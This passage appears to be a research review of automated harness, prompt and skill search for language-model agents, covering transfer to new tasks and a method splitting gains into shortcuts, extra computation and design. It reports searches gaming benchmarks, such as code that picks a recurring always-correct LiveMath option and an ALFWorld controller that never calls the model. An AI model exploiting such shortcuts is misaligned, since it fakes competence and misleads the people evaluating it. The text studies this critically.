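Models treat the same kind of text differently. Multiplying the last two columns shows that Opus both loaded and followed a skill in 72 percent of its runs, and Qwen3-32B in under 4 percent. In one run, Qwen3-32B found the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger action, so the system ignored it. In another, it loaded a skill, treated it as a ready-made script, and gave up when the first attempt failed, although the skill listed alternatives. Its adherence also fell over the course of a task, from 0.52 just after loading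 to 0.13 at the final check on a scale from 0 to 1, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability benefit most from an evolved harness and weak models least, with strong models in between because they have less left to gain. The pass rates support this only in part. Qwen3-32B gained more points on SWE-bench than any Claude model and as much as Opus on SkillsBench. It gained least only on the third benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external tools. Each SkillsBench task is worth about 1.2 points, so many of the differences there amount to a few tasks. The loading and following rates are stronger evidence than the ranking of gains, because they show directly that a harness can contain a written procedure that has no effect.

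### What the proposer brings

The proposer plays no part once the agent is finished, but its choices remain in the agent's text and code. Lin and colleagues compared seven models as proposers and found that the choice hardly affected scores. The proposers' average gains differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and no proposer was best on all of them. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest average gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Opus. On one task, Opus as executor had failed to filter the data for a certain kind of event. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus, as proposers, wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill fixed the mistake.

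But all seven worked from the same instructions, and other experiments suggest that instructions to the proposer matter. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a list of questions about each failed example before it revised a prompt. Without the list, the best prompt's validation accuracy fell from 68 to 61 percent on GSM8K and from 92 to 87 percent on MultiArith, another set of math problems. Removing a description of how the prompt and question fit together lowered the GSM8K score to 63 but raised the MultiArith score to 93, so some of these differences are probably noise. In one Promptbreeder run, a request to summarize and improve an instruction produced a better prompt 24 percent of the time, while a request for a list of 100 hints did so about 3 percent of the time.

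Meta Agent Search depends on GPT-4's knowledge and taste as well as the score, because its prompt calls for "interestingly new" agents. If, on review, GPT-4 judges its design not interesting enough compared with the archive, it has to suggest another and should avoid anything too similar to the previous agent. The search can therefore discard a plain design without evaluating it, even if it would have scored well.

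The starting designs matter too. When the archive left them out, the best agent from the DROP search scored 73.9 instead of 79.4. But the math search did better without them, which Hu and colleagues attribute to more varied exploration. They report one result per condition, so ordinary variation between searches may explain part of both differences.

The finished agents show some of the proposer's influence. Two agents that the paper prints from the science search consult physics, chemistry and biology experts. The domain description names those three subjects, and one of the starting designs already used physics and chemistry experts. The scores may have helped these agents survive, but the roles probably came from the text GPT-4 was given.

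A proposer can also disregard the evaluator's evidence, and this can limit the search because the evaluator can only choose among the candidates the proposer writes. When Ye and colleagues used GPT-4 to improve a prompt for base-9 addition, it sometimes produced responses saying that the prompt was right and the reference answers were wrong, although its instructions described the answers as "absolutely correct".

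### What code can fix in advance

The argument that the underlying models govern behavior is weaker when the artifact is a program. Code can determine what an agent does regardless of how the executor would have behaved. A search can even return a program that never calls the model, in which case changing the executor has no effect. Even when the executor does all the tasks, the harness around it can greatly affect performance. With the model, tools, budget and evaluator held constant, *Self-Harness* raised the pass rate of the model GLM-5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, from 44.4 to 85.0 percent.

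*BOXBOX* (2026) studies agents that revise their own harnesses while working to make software faster. Their edits include both text and code. One written rule requires the agent to alternate between measuring the old and new versions when an apparent gain is close to the noise. The rule works only if the executor identifies the gain as small, recalls the rule and follows it. Another edit makes the program recover the session instead of stopping with an error when the command shell exits unexpectedly, whichever executor is used. A third automatically condenses the agent's accumulated context once it contains enough messages, so an executor that works in a few long messages will trigger it later than one that sends many short ones.

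The same contrast appears in two agents from the ADAS paper. In Self-Refine, the loop stops if a critic declares the answer correct, so the executor's judgment determines how long the agent works. One of the discovered science agents also asks its critics whether the answer is correct, but it never uses their verdicts and has the model revise the answer even if every critic is certain it is right.

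Code therefore matters most where the program carries out a step itself, such as running a test, counting attempts or discarding text. Written instructions matter most when the executor reads them, can follow them, and would have acted differently without them, as with the definition of hate speech. The model determines whatever the code and instructions leave open. A prompt like "SOLUTION" leaves nearly everything open, and even a long program leaves the content of each reply to the model.

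If someone asks that science agent what caused the First World War, its code will make the usual 21 model calls, whichever model runs it. Its text will still assign the roles of physicist, chemist, biologist and science generalist, and a model that follows instructions closely will stay in those roles more than one that doesn't. But the model will determine what the physicist writes about 1914 and whether any of the four points out that this is not a science question, because nothing in the agent's text or code covers the case.

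## How much of the gain survives on new tasks and subjects

The four views make different predictions for tasks further from the search set. An agent that always did whatever scores highest would keep its gain wherever the executor had room to improve. An agent built from general methods would keep its gain only where those methods still correct mistakes. If the agent is fitted to the benchmark, a loss should appear at the benchmark's edge or sooner. If the executor's training determines performance, scores on distant tasks should fall toward what the executor achieves alone.

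### New items from the same benchmark

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on tasks in law, general knowledge, instruction following, competition math and privacy. Each search ran for at most three rounds and returned the revised prompt with the highest accuracy on 14 to 32 validation questions. In 17 searches that returned a revised prompt, accuracy on those questions was on average 7.9 percentage points higher than with the starting prompt. On separate test sets of 30 to 66 questions, it was 5.2 points higher, so about two thirds of the gain survived.

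Results varied widely between searches. A prompt for removing private details from queries gained 23.3 points in validation and 26.3 on the test. A prompt for recognizing hearsay gained 12 points on 25 validation statements but lost 2 points on 49 test statements, where it corrected eight wrong answers and made nine correct ones wrong. Of the 12 searches that raised validation accuracy, three lowered test accuracy.

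The winning prompt was chosen by its score on the validation questions, which GPT-5 also saw from the second round on. Some of the 2.7-point difference therefore comes from luck in selection, and some may come from tailoring the prompt to those questions. Such tailoring can have a large effect. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave GPT-5 the test examples as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3 percent, compared with 73.4 percent without them.

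Whole harnesses have sometimes kept more of their gain on new tasks. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports held-out gains on six benchmarks with Qwen3.6-27B as the executor. Two were larger than the gains on the training tasks, three were 86 to 92 percent as large, and one was 65 percent as large. The paper cautions that each ratio divides one noisy estimate by another, so a small training gain can inflate it.

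In *HarnessCompass*, the harness seems to have remained partly fitted to the search tasks even when run with a new model. Zhang and colleagues found the harness with GPT-5.4, then ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 8.0 points on the 50 search tasks and 3.4 on the 450 others. Lucky runs by GPT-5.4 can't explain why Sonnet gained more on the search tasks, but 8.0 points there amounts to only four tasks.

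*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports the worst result on new problems from the same set used for tuning. Singh re-implemented the prompt optimizer GEPA and used it to tune prompts for GPT-4o-mini on 30 hard arithmetic problems. On 50 others, the tuned prompts averaged 34.0 percent over five searches, while the original prompt scored 62.4 percent and a fixed prompt written for math scored 70.0 percent.

Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, but the training scores don't fit that explanation well. An overfitted prompt should do well on its own training problems, but a prompt from the first round of one search solved only 36.7 percent of them. The starting prompt solved about a third of the training problems and 62.4 percent of the test problems. A random split would rarely produce such a gap, so the problems or the scoring probably differed between the two measurements. On a second benchmark of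 logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts and the starting prompt both scored 79.2 percent. The arithmetic result is a reason for caution with small search sets, but it doesn't establish that GEPA usually does harm with them.

### New topics

A larger test of GEPA found a gain with even fewer search tasks. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*) used GEPA to revise the two main prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 proposed the revisions. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong and otherwise up to 1, depending on whether its links work and whether the cited pages are relevant and support its claims.

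The team sorted tasks by source article so that no topic appeared in more than one set. They used 24 tasks for the search, 24 for validation and 500 for testing. The main search raised the mean test score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95 percent interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two repeat searches produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the same test. The validation gains were larger and varied more. They were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147, in the same order, so between 39 and 76 percent of the validation gain remained on the test tasks.

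The change of topic is the obvious suspect for the loss. Nearly half the words in the main search's winning prompt belonged to lists of training questions with their answers, which would be useless on other topics. Lumer and colleagues tested this by running the same prompt on questions closer to the search set:

| Questions | Number | Gain over the starting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Validation questions, which chose the prompt | 24 | 0.202 |
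| The training questions themselves | 24 | 0.090 |
| New questions on the training topics | 96 | 0.112 |
| New questions on new topics | 500 | 0.079 |

The gain was about as large on new topics as on the training questions. It was much larger only on the 24 questions used to select the winning prompt. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from selecting on a small set with a noisy judge, and would have appeared even if the topics had stayed the same. The copied answers seem not to have helped. On new questions about the training topics, the prompt gained 0.071 where it held copied answers and 0.154 where it held none.

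The rules that carried over don't depend on the topic. They include putting the answer first, attaching one claim to each citation and checking that the cited page supports the claim. The proposer seems to have needed detailed feedback to find them. In a separate experiment with 120 test tasks, prompts gained 0.075 when the proposer received comments on each aspect of citation quality and lost 0.021 when it received only the total score. Each figure averages only two searches. But the scoring formula was the same in both conditions, so the form of the feedback affected what transferred, which counts against treating the formula as the agent's whole objective.

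### New benchmarks and subjects

*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of several search systems on benchmarks other than the ones used in the search, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. Agents from ADAS scored lower on each of three benchmarks when the search had used a different benchmark than when it had used the same one. The loss was 1.9 points on GSM8K after a search on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 2.6 points on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, after a search on HumanEval, a similar set. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the loss after a search on HumanEval was 3.9 points.

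These losses compare a transferred agent with one found on the new benchmark, so they don't show whether the transferred agent is better or worse than the plain model. An agent can lose two points by this measure and still score seven points above the plain model. The table therefore subtracts GPT-4o-mini's score without any workflow, which the same paper reports. AutoFlow and AFlow search for workflows, while MaAS learns to choose among ready-made designs for each question.

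| System | GSM8K, searched there | GSM8K, from MATH | MBPP, searched there | MBPP, from HumanEval | HotpotQA, searched there | HotpotQA, from HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | −1.0 | −2.9 | −3.8 | −6.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| AutoFlow | +1.8 | −0.2 | +5.9 | +2.9 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| AFlow | +3.8 | +2.0 | +9.4 | +7.0 | +2.9 | −0.6 |
| MaAS | +5.1 | +3.4 | +10.3 | +7.6 | +1.8 | −0.9 |

When moved to new tasks within math or within programming, AFlow and MaAS kept between 53 and 75 percent of their gains. When moved from programming to HotpotQA, all four systems scored below the plain model, though AFlow and MaAS were less than a point below it. That move changed both the subject and the scoring, which went from unit tests to word overlap with a reference answer.

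The ADAS agents scored below the plain model here even on the benchmarks used to find them, so they had no gain to carry over to new tasks. Hu and colleagues, who invented ADAS, had reported large leads with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini may make fewer errors for elaborate designs to correct, or the later team may have run ADAS less well than Hu and colleagues did.

Li and colleagues are also promoting a rival method, HierFlow, which designs a new workflow for each question while answering it. They report zero losses for HierFlow because it has no finished artifact to transfer. The losses they report for ADAS are also small. The scores are consistent with a test of 341 MBPP problems, on which 2.6 points would be nine problems.

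AFlow's gains fell more steeply in a second comparison, *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 questions from each of 11 benchmarks and all 30 problems from AIME 2025, a math competition. AFlow raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy by 9.3 points on the math and programming benchmarks that counted as familiar and by 4.5 points on the unfamiliar ones. In question answering, it raised F1 by 13.9 points on familiar benchmarks but lowered it by 0.2 points on unfamiliar ones.

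FlowSteer gained 13.3 points on the familiar math and programming benchmarks and 11.9 on the unfamiliar ones, but it removed 54 percent of the errors on the familiar tasks and only 21 percent on the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar tasks were harder and left far more errors to correct, since GPT-4o-mini alone solved 43.9 percent of them, compared with 75.4 percent of the familiar tasks. FlowSteer is also a model trained by reinforcement learning to build a new workflow for each question. Its transfer is evidence about a designer that receives feedback on the new task, like the hyperagents' meta agents, and only weak evidence about a finished agent used unchanged.

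*Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a third set of figures, in which its method, CE-Graph, transfers better than AFlow and MaAS. CE-Graph's figures should not count as evidence for it, because the table's caption calls them "target projections" that "must be replaced with real experimental data". The AFlow and MaAS rows have no such label, but they conflict with HierFlow's results. They show both methods doing slightly better on GSM8K after a search on MATH than after one on GSM8K. The paper's main results agree with HierFlow's about ADAS, which scored below plain GPT-4o-mini on all five benchmarks.

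### Whole harnesses on other benchmarks

Searches over whole harnesses can reduce performance on new tasks even when the subject stays the same. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tests transfer between BaxBench and SecRepoBench, two benchmarks that check whether code is both correct and secure. Harnesses found by Meta-Harness, the system of Lee and colleagues, scored below the starting harness in both directions, with 39.3 percent against 42.9 on BaxBench and 36.7 against 46.7 on SecRepoBench.

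The paper's own method stores general and benchmark-specific parts separately, and uses only the general parts on a new benchmark. It scored 57.1 percent on BaxBench and 70.0 percent on SecRepoBench. A search on SecRepoBench itself reached 76.7 percent, so by that comparison the method kept 78 percent of the available gain. The percentages are consistent with sets of 28 and 30 tasks, so Meta-Harness's losses may amount to one task and three tasks, and the new method's gains to four and seven. A third benchmark, with 357 tasks that each ask for a single function, provides some further support. The harness found on BaxBench gained about 14 points there in both C and C++, although BaxBench contains neither language.

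*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods using the same starting harness and model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each method learned from runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The team then ran the finished harnesses three times on each of the 113 programming tasks in DeepSWE, where the starting harness solved 73.2 percent. In the table, repairs are points gained by solving tasks the starting harness had failed, and breakages are points lost by failing tasks it had solved.

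| Method | Repairs | Breakages | Net change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransHarness | +13.0 | −9.7 | +3.2 | 76.4 |
| RRSI | +11.5 | −11.2 | +0.3 | 73.5 |
| Self-Harness | +13.3 | −13.0 | +0.3 | 73.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +12.7 | −16.8 | −4.1 | 69.0 |

The repairs were similar for all four methods, and the breakages made most of the difference. Xia and colleagues show why breakages matter so much for a strong agent. Let $p_0$ be the share of tasks that the starting harness solves, $r$ the share of its failures that the new harness repairs, and $q$ the share of its successes that the new harness breaks. The change in the score is

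$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

A harness that repairs a share $r$ of an agent's failures and breaks a share $q$ of its successes raises the success rate only if $q < r(1-p_0)/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the success rate without the harness. With $p_0 = 0.732$, a harness that repairs half the failures lowers the success rate if it breaks more than about 18 percent of the successes. An instruction that helped a weak agent can therefore harm a strong one, even if it repairs the same share of failures.

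Running the starting harness twice would also produce some repairs and breakages, because the executor's results vary between attempts. The net changes are also small. A difference of 0.3 points is one attempt out of 339, and 3.2 points is 11 attempts. The comparison also puts RRSI at a disadvantage. Its acceptance rule had rejected every candidate, so a user following the rule would have kept the starting harness, but the team tested the highest-scoring rejected candidate.

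The number of search tasks also affected the result. TransHarness's own method lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points when it learned from 25 tasks and by 2.4 points with 50, but raised it by 1.2 points with 75 and by 3.2 points with 100. The target benchmark was the same throughout, so its distance from the search tasks can't explain these differences.

*HierFlow*, *FlowSteer*, *Harmony Harness* and *TransHarness* each report that their own method transfers best. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so the reported gaps are probably exaggerated.

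### Graded tests

Few studies test a single harness on tasks that differ to varying degrees from those used to develop it. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 long tasks in which an agent tries to improve a program or model, each scored from 0 to 1. The researchers, at Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, picked three of the 15 tasks about optimizing computer systems. Claude Opus 4.8 then revised the Claude Code harness over four rounds while Meituan's model LongCat-2.0 did the tasks.

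The new harness raised the average score over the original by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other 12 in the same family. With GPT-5.5 as the executor, the gain on systems tasks was 0.03. Unrelated families, such as puzzles and GPU programming, showed no clear gain.

This is the neatest decline in the literature, but it rests on few tasks. A rise of 0.72 on one of the 12 remaining systems tasks would account for the entire average gain of 0.06. The GPT-5.5 figure reflects a change of model, so it doesn't show what happens further from the search tasks. Some of the first drop, from 0.12 to 0.06, would also be expected because the search had repeatedly used the three tasks.

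The harness's new instructions tell the executor to work out what the scoring program rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore the best version before finishing. These sound useful for any task with an automatic score. Li and colleagues suggest that three tasks from one family reveal little about what other families reward. Another possible reason is that a rule helps only if the executor would otherwise break it. Even with the original harness, LongCat's final versions kept an average of 96 percent of each run's best score, so restoring the best version could add little.

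Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, a study from Salesforce, arranged four tests by how far the final tasks were from the search:

- On the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks used for the search, the gain was 7.7 points.
- On 41 new tasks from another command-line benchmark, after a search on 94 of its other tasks, the gain was 7.3 points, or three tasks.
- On real web tasks, after a search on synthetic ones, success rose from 43.5 to 93.0 percent.
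- The harness from Terminal-Bench also ran unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's average gain of about 17 points across the four tests implies a gain of only a few points there.

The gains don't fall steadily as tasks become less like those used in the search. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their search develops general competence, but the results at different distances come from different benchmarks and sometimes different models. The gain of nearly 50 points on web tasks may mainly reflect how poorly the starting harness did there, but it shows that a large gain can survive a change from synthetic to real tasks.

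### Whether distance predicts the loss

Gains usually shrink on new tasks, for two reasons. First, an agent or prompt tends to do worse on fresh tasks, even ones similar to those used to select it, largely because luck helped it get selected. The deep-research study shows that this drop can account for most of the loss. Second, the method may not suit the new task. AFlow and MaAS kept more than half of their gains within math and within programming but lost all of them on HotpotQA. The math agents from ADAS kept at most 45 percent of the available gain in reading and none in science.

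The second kind of loss is only a tendency. Wang and colleagues found no average gain even on new tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench itself, while the deep-research prompt kept its gain on 254 new topics. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents transferred well from SWE-bench to Polyglot but poorly from Polyglot to SWE-bench. Distance can't explain that difference because it is the same in both directions, though a change of model may have contributed. A better predictor is whether the new tasks still need what the artifact adds. For example, rules about citations are useful in a report on any subject, but a workflow for writing and testing code helps little with a question about two films.

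These results support a limited version of the general-methods view, in which search can find methods that work beyond their benchmark, mainly when the form of the task stays the same and the executor still makes the mistakes the method corrects. Benchmark fitting explains much of the first drop, more because search selects candidates that scored well by luck than because they memorized answers. The results are also evidence against using the evaluator to predict behavior everywhere, since an agent that always did what scored highest would not score lower than the plain model on HotpotQA.

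On distant subjects, most of the score comes from the underlying model. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.3 on HotpotQA by itself and between 62.8 and 66.6 inside the workflows found by searching on HumanEval. Anyone using one of these agents or prompts on a new subject should expect roughly the plain model's performance, and should also run the plain model to see whether the agent or prompt helps.

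## Whether the gain comes from shortcuts, extra computation or better design

For someone with a new kind of task, the source of a harness's gain matters more than its size. Suppose three harnesses each gain 20 points on a search set. The first always picks the same answer option, which happens to be right throughout the benchmark. The second runs the executor five times and takes a vote, and the third warns the executor when an edit to a file has failed. On unfamiliar tasks, the first harness loses its gain, and does worse than the old harness if that option is wrong there. The gain from voting often remains, but running the old harness five times and taking a vote would achieve the same without a search. The warning still helps wherever the executor overlooks failed edits.

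### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured these sources separately in 25 settings, each combining a search system, a benchmark and an executor. The 11 executors were nine Qwen models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and two Claude models. Sixteen settings used Meta-Harness, and three used AHE, the method from the Terminal-Bench experiments. The other six used *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which edits only a skill, a written document of instructions.

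The benchmarks were LiveMath (multiple-choice questions on recent research mathematics), ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), CREATE (which rewards large and varied sets of good answers) and SWE-bench Verified.

Let $s_{\text{old}}$ be the starting harness's score on the search set, and $s_{\text{new}}$ the score of the harness the search returned. An analysis agent, working from written instructions, builds two more harnesses for comparison. One is the old harness with enough extra computation to match the new one, and it scores $s_{\text{matched}}$. The other is the new harness with every detected shortcut switched off and the rest left alone, and it scores $s_{\text{disabled}}$. The three parts of the gain are

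$$T = s_{\text{matched}} - s_{\text{old}}, \qquad G = s_{\text{disabled}} - s_{\text{matched}}, \qquad O = s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{disabled}}$$

$T$ is the gain from computation alone, $O$ is the score the new harness loses without its shortcuts, and $G$ is the remainder. The three add up to the total gain, $s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}$, because the intermediate scores cancel.

Ding and colleagues count a mechanism as a shortcut, or overfitting, if it raises the score through a pattern specific to the benchmark or the search set instead of making the agent better at the intended task. Examples include stored answers, rules that match particular wording, and thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics. A person checks how the agent matches computation and which shortcuts it proposes to disable. If the total gain is not statistically significant, the method does not divide it into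 shares.

In one setting, Meta-Harness searched on 48 SWE-bench tasks with Qwen3-4B as the executor. The new harness solved 13 more tasks than the old one, a gain of 27.1 points, which divides as follows:

- **Computation, three tasks.** The new harness made 1.44 times as many model calls. To match it, the team counted a task as solved if the old harness passed on any of three attempts instead of two.
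- **Shortcuts, three tasks.** The new harness warned the executor when a patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful fixes in the search set were usually short. The team disabled this warning.
- **Remainder, seven tasks.** The other changes included telling the executor when a command had not modified any file.

These parts make up 23, 23 and 54 percent of the gain. But the significance test covers only the total, and a part worth three tasks could easily have come out as one or five.

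### Large differences between benchmarks

The total gain was significant in 21 of the 25 settings. In those, shortcuts accounted for 54 percent of the gain on average and extra computation for 14 percent, leaving 32 percent. Shortcuts and computation together explained more than half of the gain in 14 settings. The average shares for each benchmark, however, look very different from one another:

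| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Shortcuts | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings. If each benchmark counted equally, the shares would be 44 percent for shortcuts, 22 percent for computation and 34 percent for the remainder.

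On CREATE, the searches mostly found ways to produce more answers. A Meta-Harness search for Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 20 model calls per question, each with a differently worded request. Running the old harness with the same computation gave 49 percent of the gain. With Qwen3.6-35B, the old harness did better than the new one when both used the same computation. Parallel sampling similarly beat harness evolution on Terminal-Bench. SkillOpt can't change the number of calls, and neither of its CREATE searches produced a significant gain.

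Extra attempts can't replace every kind of improvement, because they help little if the agent makes the same mistake each time. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 repeated attempts with its starting skill and counted a success if any attempt passed. On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, this scored within 0.4 points of the skill their search had found, which had gained only 2.3 points. On SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits workbooks, the new skill had gained 35.6 points, and repeated attempts scored 31 points below it.

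The best evidence that the gain comes from better design is on SWE-bench. With Qwen3-30B as the executor, the new harness solved 16 more search tasks, and 15 of them belong to the remainder. One of its changes was to detect when the program had failed to read the action the executor requested. This change isn't specific to SWE-bench, and the new harness also outperformed the old one on held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing on the same benchmark under AHE, perhaps because it makes fewer such mistakes.

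A large remainder did not guarantee transfer, though. For Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, the method assigned the whole gain to the remainder, yet both new harnesses did worse than the old ones on 50 held-out tasks. Their gains on the search set were only four and six tasks, and some of that may have been luck, which the method includes in the remainder because it has no separate term for it. The significance test compares the winner with the starting harness and doesn't adjust for how many candidates the search tried. Even without that problem, solving four extra tasks and losing none is weak evidence, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

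### The answer that was always right

The shortcut in LiveMath came from an attempt to prevent a different one. To stop models from testing each option against the question instead of reasoning, He, Yu and colleagues (2026), who introduced the benchmark in *LiveMathematicianBench*, replaced the correct option in some questions with the sentence "One of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven." A model then has to find the true statement among the other options and work out that it can be strengthened. But the replacement sentence appears only where it is the right answer, so an agent that recognizes it can choose it without doing the mathematics.

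Models tend not to choose the sentence on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.5 percent on the standard test and 17.6 percent on the version designed to resist substitution, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. A rule that favors the sentence could therefore raise scores a lot.

The sentence was an option in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct in all 21. All three search systems found this out:

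- Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the sentence and returns that option before calling the executor.
- SkillOpt made it the "working default" in its skill.
- AHE added an instruction to the prompt to treat the option as a serious candidate and choose it whenever a stronger statement holds.

Testing on held-out questions could not expose the shortcut, because the same sentence was the correct option in 53 of the 124 test questions. The Meta-Harness agent built for Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 of these correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall accuracy of 60 percent would look like good transfer to anyone who did not separate the two groups.

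An independent experiment shows that such a rule can also do harm. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested a LiveMath skill that another system, Trace2Skill, had distilled from Qwen3.5-9B's own attempts. The skill raised accuracy from 11.2 to 71.5 percent on the 53 questions with the recurring option, but lowered it from 52.7 to 43.7 percent on the other 71. Overall accuracy still rose from about 35 to 56 percent, so a search that scored only overall accuracy would keep the skill.

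With Claude Sonnet 5, the same skill gained 6.6 points on the first group and lost 4.9 on the second, for a net change of zero. Jin and colleagues defined the groups after seeing the skill. They also didn't test the rule separately from the rest of the document, so the other instructions may have contributed to these changes.

This evidence casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' interpretation of their LiveMath results. They reported that SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on held-out LiveMath questions from 37.6 to 66.9 percent with a single accepted edit. One rule in the edited skill is to "prefer a justified stronger-result option over true but weaker corollaries". They call rules like this procedural and see them as evidence of transferable knowledge.

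Another of their experiments suggests that much of the LiveMath gain came from something very simple. GPT-5.5 reached 59.1 percent when SkillOpt had a single training question and 70.5 percent when it had the whole training set. On SpreadsheetBench, the corresponding scores were 47.5 and 78.0 percent. One question could be enough for a model to learn to favor a recurring sentence, but it would need more examples to learn the many ways of mishandling a workbook. Yang and colleagues did find gains of 1.3 to 3.7 points when they moved a skill from OlympiadBench to another math benchmark, but that experiment didn't test the LiveMath rule.

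### A controller that never calls the model

In ALFWorld, an agent is given an instruction, such as to heat an object and put it somewhere, and moves around a simulated home by choosing text commands. Meta-Harness searched for harnesses for five Qwen models, using Claude Opus 4.8 to propose them. All five new harnesses completed all 50 games used in the search. Ding and colleagues attribute 98 percent of the gain to shortcuts.

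The harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It contains a table of the likely locations of 47 kinds of object, patterns for extracting the goal from the instruction, and a recipe for each chore: the microwave for heating, the fridge for cooling and the sink for cleaning. At each step, the program chooses the next command from these rules and never calls the language model. The old harness, which did call it, had completed none of the search games.

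This controller also completed 112 of 120 held-out games, or 93.3 percent. The search games covered three types of chore in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. Ding and colleagues deliberately broadened the test by adding bedrooms and three more types of chore, which made up 75 of the 120 games. Since the controller failed only eight games, it completed at least 67 of those 75. By the usual standards, this is excellent transfer to new kinds of task.

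The likely explanation is that Claude Opus 4.8's training data covered ALFWorld, a public benchmark from 2021. None of the search games involved cooling anything, yet the code includes a cooling recipe. The model may have written rules for the whole simulation, including the chores that the experimenters had withheld. If so, the held-out games tested chores already covered in the model's training, which withholding them from the search couldn't prevent.

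The controller is also a clear exception to the view that the executor governs behavior on distant tasks, because its behavior depends on the wording and layout of the simulation. In the code that Ding and colleagues print, the controller adds a cooling step only if the instruction contains the word "cool". A request to chill a tomato would apparently get no such step, although even a small language model can recognize that "chill" and "cool" mean the same thing.

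SkillOpt put similar recipes and likely locations into a written skill for Qwen3.5-4B. Shortcuts accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the gain, compared with 93 percent for the Meta-Harness agent built for the same model. Part of the difference may be that the executor must still interpret a written skill and choose each action.

### What validation caught

Outside ALFWorld, much of the gain did not carry over to ordinary held-out tasks. The gain on those tasks was smaller than on the search set in 13 of 15 settings and less than half as large in eight. In four, the new harness did worse than the old one.

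Ding and colleagues also used all 16 Meta-Harness settings to test whether choosing the winner by validation score helps. They scored every candidate on a validation set, showed the proposer only the average, and compared the candidate with the best validation score to the one with the best search score. On held-out tasks, the validation winner did better in 10 settings and worse in six. A fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 flips about 23 percent of the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence that validation helps.

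The average improvements of 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench are more encouraging. LiveMath improved by only 0.8 points, as expected when the recurring option is also correct in the validation questions. The average score on CREATE fell slightly.

In 14 of the 16 settings, the validation winner's gain on held-out tasks was still smaller than the search winner's gain on the search set. Luck in selecting the search winner would often produce that result even without shortcuts.

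Small validation sets can also lead to the wrong choice. Jin and colleagues describe a search on HotpotQA questions that rejected a new skill after it solved 10 of 20 validation tasks, one fewer than the human-written skill it started from. On 300 test questions, the rejected skill scored 60.6 and the human-written one 49.0. Liu and colleagues selected a LiveMath skill for GPT-5.5 that gained 5.7 points in validation, where each of the 18 questions was worth more than five points, but lost 6.6 on the test. Nine of the 11 new skills they selected by validation score improved the test score.

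### How far the three parts can be trusted

Ding and colleagues call $O$ a lower bound on overfitting, because the analysis agent and the reviewer may miss a shortcut or be unable to disable one without damaging something else. The gain from any shortcut they leave in place remains in $G$, so $G$ is an upper bound on improvement that generalizes. Both bounds hold only if the reviewer classified the disabled mechanisms correctly. If the agent removes a useful rule by mistake, $O$ comes out too high and $G$ too low.

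The split also depends on the order of the comparisons. Suppose the old harness solves 10 tasks with one attempt and 15 with three, while a better design solves 16 with one attempt and 17 with three. The method would attribute five of the added tasks to computation and two to design. But for a user limited to one attempt, the better design solves six more tasks. The results differ because extra attempts and better design can solve some of the same tasks, and the method attributes those tasks to computation.

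$O$ is also limited because it describes one finished harness, not what the search could have found. A proposer that has discovered the recurring LiveMath option has little reason to look for another way to answer those 21 questions. If someone had removed the option before the search began, the proposer might have found something more useful, or it might have found nothing.

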